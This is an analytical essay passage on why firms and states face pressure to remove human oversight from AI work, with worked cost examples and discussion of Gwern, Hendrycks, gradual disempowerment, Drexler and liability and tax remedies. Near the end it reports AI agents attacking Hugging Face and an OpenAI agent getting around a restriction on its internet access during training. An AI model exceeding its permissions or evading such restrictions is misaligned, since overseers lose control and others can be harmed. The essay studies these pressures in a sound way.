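Delaying useful work also does harm. If a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for a month's review would lead to about 83 deaths, so the review is justified only if it prevents more harm than that. OpenAI's Sam Altman gives a more urgent example in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. He says he has never heard anyone argue that AI shouldn't intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to wait, though he has also never heard anyone argue that it should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

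The downsides in ordinary work are smaller but more frequent. Anthropic reports that business users of automatic review produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive teams may have been the most likely to adopt it.

Suppose a clinic's website is down and the clinic loses 10 bookings an hour. An agent has a repair ready, but the developer can't review it for 75 minutes, and waiting would lose the clinic 12.5 bookings. If 5% of repairs are flawed, a flawed one loses 200 bookings, and she catches 80% of flaws, reviewing the repair first saves 8 bookings on average. The clinic therefore does better if the repair goes live at once and she reviews it afterwards. If a flawed repair could expose patients' records, and the clinic considered that as bad as losing 5,000 bookings, reviewing it first would save the equivalent of 200 bookings on average, and the repair should wait.

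## Does the limit push firms and states to remove people?

As agents get faster, a firm gains more by cutting the human share of the work. Suppose the developer's firm leaves all sixteen decisions on each booking page to her, so direction takes 4 of the original 40 hours, or 10%. A rival lets its agents make most of those decisions, which cuts direction to 48 minutes, or 2%. With agents 100 times as fast as a person, her firm builds pages 9.2 times faster than by hand, and its rival 33.6 times faster.

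| Speed of the agents | Speed-up with a 10% human share | Speed-up with a 2% human share | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 times |
| Infinitely fast | 10 | 50 | 5 times |

With slow agents, a client would hardly notice the difference, but with fast ones the rival delivers in just over an hour what takes her firm more than four. The lead is smaller if both firms face other slow steps, such as tests and gradual release. Another 4 hours of these reduces it from 3.7 times to 1.6.

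Being 3.7 times as fast also leaves the rival room for many mistakes. If it rebuilt every page that a client rejected, it would still finish sooner on average unless clients rejected more than about 70% of its attempts. Few clients would tolerate that many failed attempts, but they can only reject a page for faults they notice.

### Why people might lose their place

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern applies Amdahl's law to the person who oversees a machine. A tool AI only gives answers, which people then act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. As the machine improves, the gain from replacing the overseer grows. Eventually, a replacement that is worse in many respects may be worth using because it is faster or cheaper.

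Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own actions learns better. For example, it can pick the most informative data or decide which experiment to run next. This is a good reason to give an agent freedom within a task, but a weaker reason to let it choose the task. The developer's agent could run its own tests of twelve page layouts while she still decided what the page was for.

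*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the same pressure as a form of evolution. Natural selection needs variation, resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how widely variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells. In his scenario, people check the output carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Companies then give their systems vaguer goals and more power, and those that hold back lose out to competitors.

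A year without corrections is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If serious errors happened at random, three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would have none. The overseer may also have stopped noticing errors.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole economies and states. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give AI systems more control, and countries that rely on people for defence or regulation to fall behind those that don't. Speed is only part of the reason, because employers must also pay taxes and social contributions for people and obey labour law, while using AI systems brings few equivalent obligations. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people for it, which makes automation harder to reverse.

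Removing people could have consequences well beyond the workplace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, spending and taxes. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to an oil-funded state, which has less need to listen to its citizens.

These scenarios give plausible reasons for the pressure to remove people, but they don't estimate how strong it is compared with the harm from the errors that people prevent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they also all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while agents still needed a good deal of human direction, the rival's lead would stop growing too.

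### Can people keep the goals and still compete?

Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them. The AI services he describes would therefore supply the same capability while people kept control of the goals.

He accepts that speed favours machine control in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different because a strategic plan guides action over a long period. The United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike.

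This answers the point about speed only where important choices are rare. Suppose a firm's directors spend one working day choosing a plan that then takes 249 days to carry out. Their choice takes 0.4% of the total time, which limits the speed-up to 250 times. But with agents 100 times as fast, the firm carries out the plan in two and a half days and needs another one. The directors would then spend more than a quarter of their time choosing plans. Choices that depend on outside events, such as an election or a new drug's approval, wouldn't become more frequent in this way.

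Drexler suggests that under time pressure a person could scan a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice". The person could then keep pace with the machines, but would depend heavily on whoever or whatever drew up the menu. Drexler also warns that competition may favour AI systems whose advice is appealing rather than sound.

He also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful takes it from them. He is probably right, since they have strong reasons to keep it. But they also decide whether to keep the people below them, and a chief executive can remove every reviewer in the firm without giving up any power.

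### When does removal pay the owner?

An owner who cares only about money removes a person from a decision when

gain > added chance of harm × size of the harm × owner's share of the harm

Suppose the developer's firm copies its rival and saves 3.2 hours of her time on each page, worth $320 at $100 an hour. The change also adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that a page exposes patients' records, and such a leak does $1 million of harm. The expected harm rises by $2,000 a page, far more than the firm saves.

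But if the firm's contract limits its liability to $50,000, its own expected loss rises by only $100. The firm gains $220 on each page, while the clinic and its patients are $1,900 worse off. The clinic might welcome the change if the firm lowered its price, because the clinic can see the price but not the added risk. The firm would have a reason to keep her making the decisions only if it had to pay at least 16% of the harm, or $160,000 for each leak.

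Removing people can also be the right choice. If it raised the chance of a leak by only 0.02 percentage points, the expected harm would rise by $200. That is less than the $320 saved, so removing them would be worthwhile even if the firm paid for all the harm.

Competition can lead firms to remove people even when they do pay for all the harm. Suppose two firms each make $1 million a year. If only one of them removes people, it takes $600,000 of the other's profit. Removing people also costs a firm $200,000 a year in extra errors, all of which it pays for itself. The first firm's yearly profit is then:

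| | Rival keeps people | Rival removes people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Firm removes people | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |

Whatever its rival does, the firm makes $400,000 more by removing people. The rival faces the same choice, so both remove people and each makes $800,000 instead of $1 million. This depends on the two firms competing for a fixed amount of business. If faster work attracted enough new clients, both could end up better off.

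States can face both problems at once. A government that lets machines respond to an attack may protect itself better than one that waits for an officer to decide, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. If one of the machines mistakes a test launch for an attack, people in both countries suffer.

### Trading, weapons and cockpits

Machines took over high-frequency trading because people were far too slow. Gwern argues that no profitable firm could keep many people in the loop, which made it hard for anyone to step in when something went wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Knight bore most of the loss, yet its competitors did not go back to trading by hand. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think without involving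 a person in every trade.

Missile defence is similar, because a defender may have only seconds to respond. With drones, a shortage of pilots added to the pressure to remove people. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough drone pilots, and sees signs that the workload was turning them into rubber stamps. By 2019, according to the essay, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could audit only afterwards.

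Chess players lost their role for a different reason. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now mostly prepare the computer's openings, so they give direction before the game instead of during it.

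Law has kept people involved in other fields. Autopilots do much of the flying on large passenger planes, but regulators still require two pilots. The rule applies to every airline, so none can undercut its competitors by flying without pilots. Gwern doubts that the pilots make flights safer overall, since human error now causes most accidents. But accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, so they don't show whether pilots make flights safer overall. In medical research, as Drexler points out, law and institutional rules require human oversight of animal experiments and of treatment.

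### What AI companies and their users have done

Claude now checks code changes automatically. These checks can support human review or replace it, because they make it less risky for people to read less of the code. Anthropic doesn't claim that people have stopped reading the changes.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which uses the company's own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index is good evidence that people are delegating more, but it doesn't show that they have given up control, because they still supervise the work that Claude leads.

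How well Claude would do without human researchers depends on the decision. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Replacing the researcher altogether would improve some decisions and worsen others, so a firm might do better to give the researcher a second opinion from Claude.

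People can also hand over nearly all of the work and still choose the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, but it supports Drexler's view that guidance doesn't have to slow the work.

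Many users give up approving individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The figure is above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study. This resembles the decline in oversight that Hendrycks predicted. But according to the study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default settings required approval for every action, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

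Since then automatic review has become the default in Claude Code, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. One company can therefore remove a human decision from many people's work at once, without each of them weighing the gain against the risk. Users can still choose a different setting, and administrators at large organisations get an email before the default changes for them.

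Other figures from the study suggest the pressure is still mild for most users. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch, though the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The Greek Courier concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. If every delay already put people at a competitive disadvantage, more of them would let the models work longer on their own.

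### Companies that slowed down

In 2026 two leading AI companies also chose to delay their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

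These pauses show that competition does not always keep companies from slowing down, and they count against the assumption of uninterrupted progress. They also fit the condition for an owner, since each company slowed down after its own systems had caused trouble, when another incident could have done it serious harm. But the companies paused to improve safeguards, and neither put a person back into every decision.

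Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps would slow a company down more, and they depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic had explained in June that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. It expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly carried on could get ahead.

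### Changing what removal is worth

Liability makes the owner pay for more of the harm. If the firm had to pay the full $1 million for each leak, removing the developer's decisions would save it $320 a page but add an expected loss of $2,000 a page, so it would keep them. Liability deters less when the firm can't pay the full amount. A firm with only $100,000 to lose would expect to lose $200 a page, so it would still remove her decisions. Compulsory insurance could fix this if insurers could tell which firms had cut back on review and charged them more.

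Liability wouldn't help the two firms that already pay for all their errors, because each gains by taking the other's business. They need a common rule that requires both to keep the same amount of human direction, or charges a firm more than $400,000 a year for dropping it. Each would then make $1 million. In Hendrycks's terms, selection can't favour firms with less human direction if all firms have the same amount. The rule would be hard to enforce, because it is easier for an inspector to count approvals than to judge whether anyone thought about them.

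Taxes also affect the incentive to replace the developer. If $20 of her $100 an hour goes on taxes and contributions that don't apply to an agent's work, $64 of the $320 saving comes from the tax system. Taxing human and AI work more equally would reduce that incentive without forbidding replacement.

When people can review work faster, removing them saves less time. Suppose better reports and tests let the developer make each decision in 3 minutes instead of 15. Her sixteen decisions then take 48 minutes and the agent's coding takes 22. She still makes every decision, and the page is ready 34 times faster than by hand, slightly ahead of the rival. Handing all the decisions to the agent would make the work about three times faster again, compared with eleven times when each decision took 15 minutes.

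Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, propose a research programme for AI of this kind. They argue that AI does not have to develop towards full automation, and attribute the present emphasis on automation to economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They want agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, respond quickly enough for a real conversation, and accept guidance while they work. If coding agents produced only finished programs, with no source code for people to read, they would replace programmers instead of helping them. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are coming to share their view after disappointing attempts at automation.

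Their programme would probably make each decision quicker. But a developer who steers one agent all day can't direct six others, so her firm's output might fall even if each page improved. Firms with many similar projects would still be tempted to let the agents work alone.

If a law only requires a person to approve each page, the firm could obey by having someone click a button, and it would still gain the $220 from ignoring the person's judgement. If inspectors caught one such page in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $22,000 to make the practice unprofitable.

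No court can make a government pay for the harm it does to other states, and a common rule would need verification, which took decades to build for nuclear missiles. But a government can benefit from making human review quicker whatever its rivals do, because its own decisions become faster. Quicker review helps much more when an officer has hours to decide than when a missile will arrive in two minutes.
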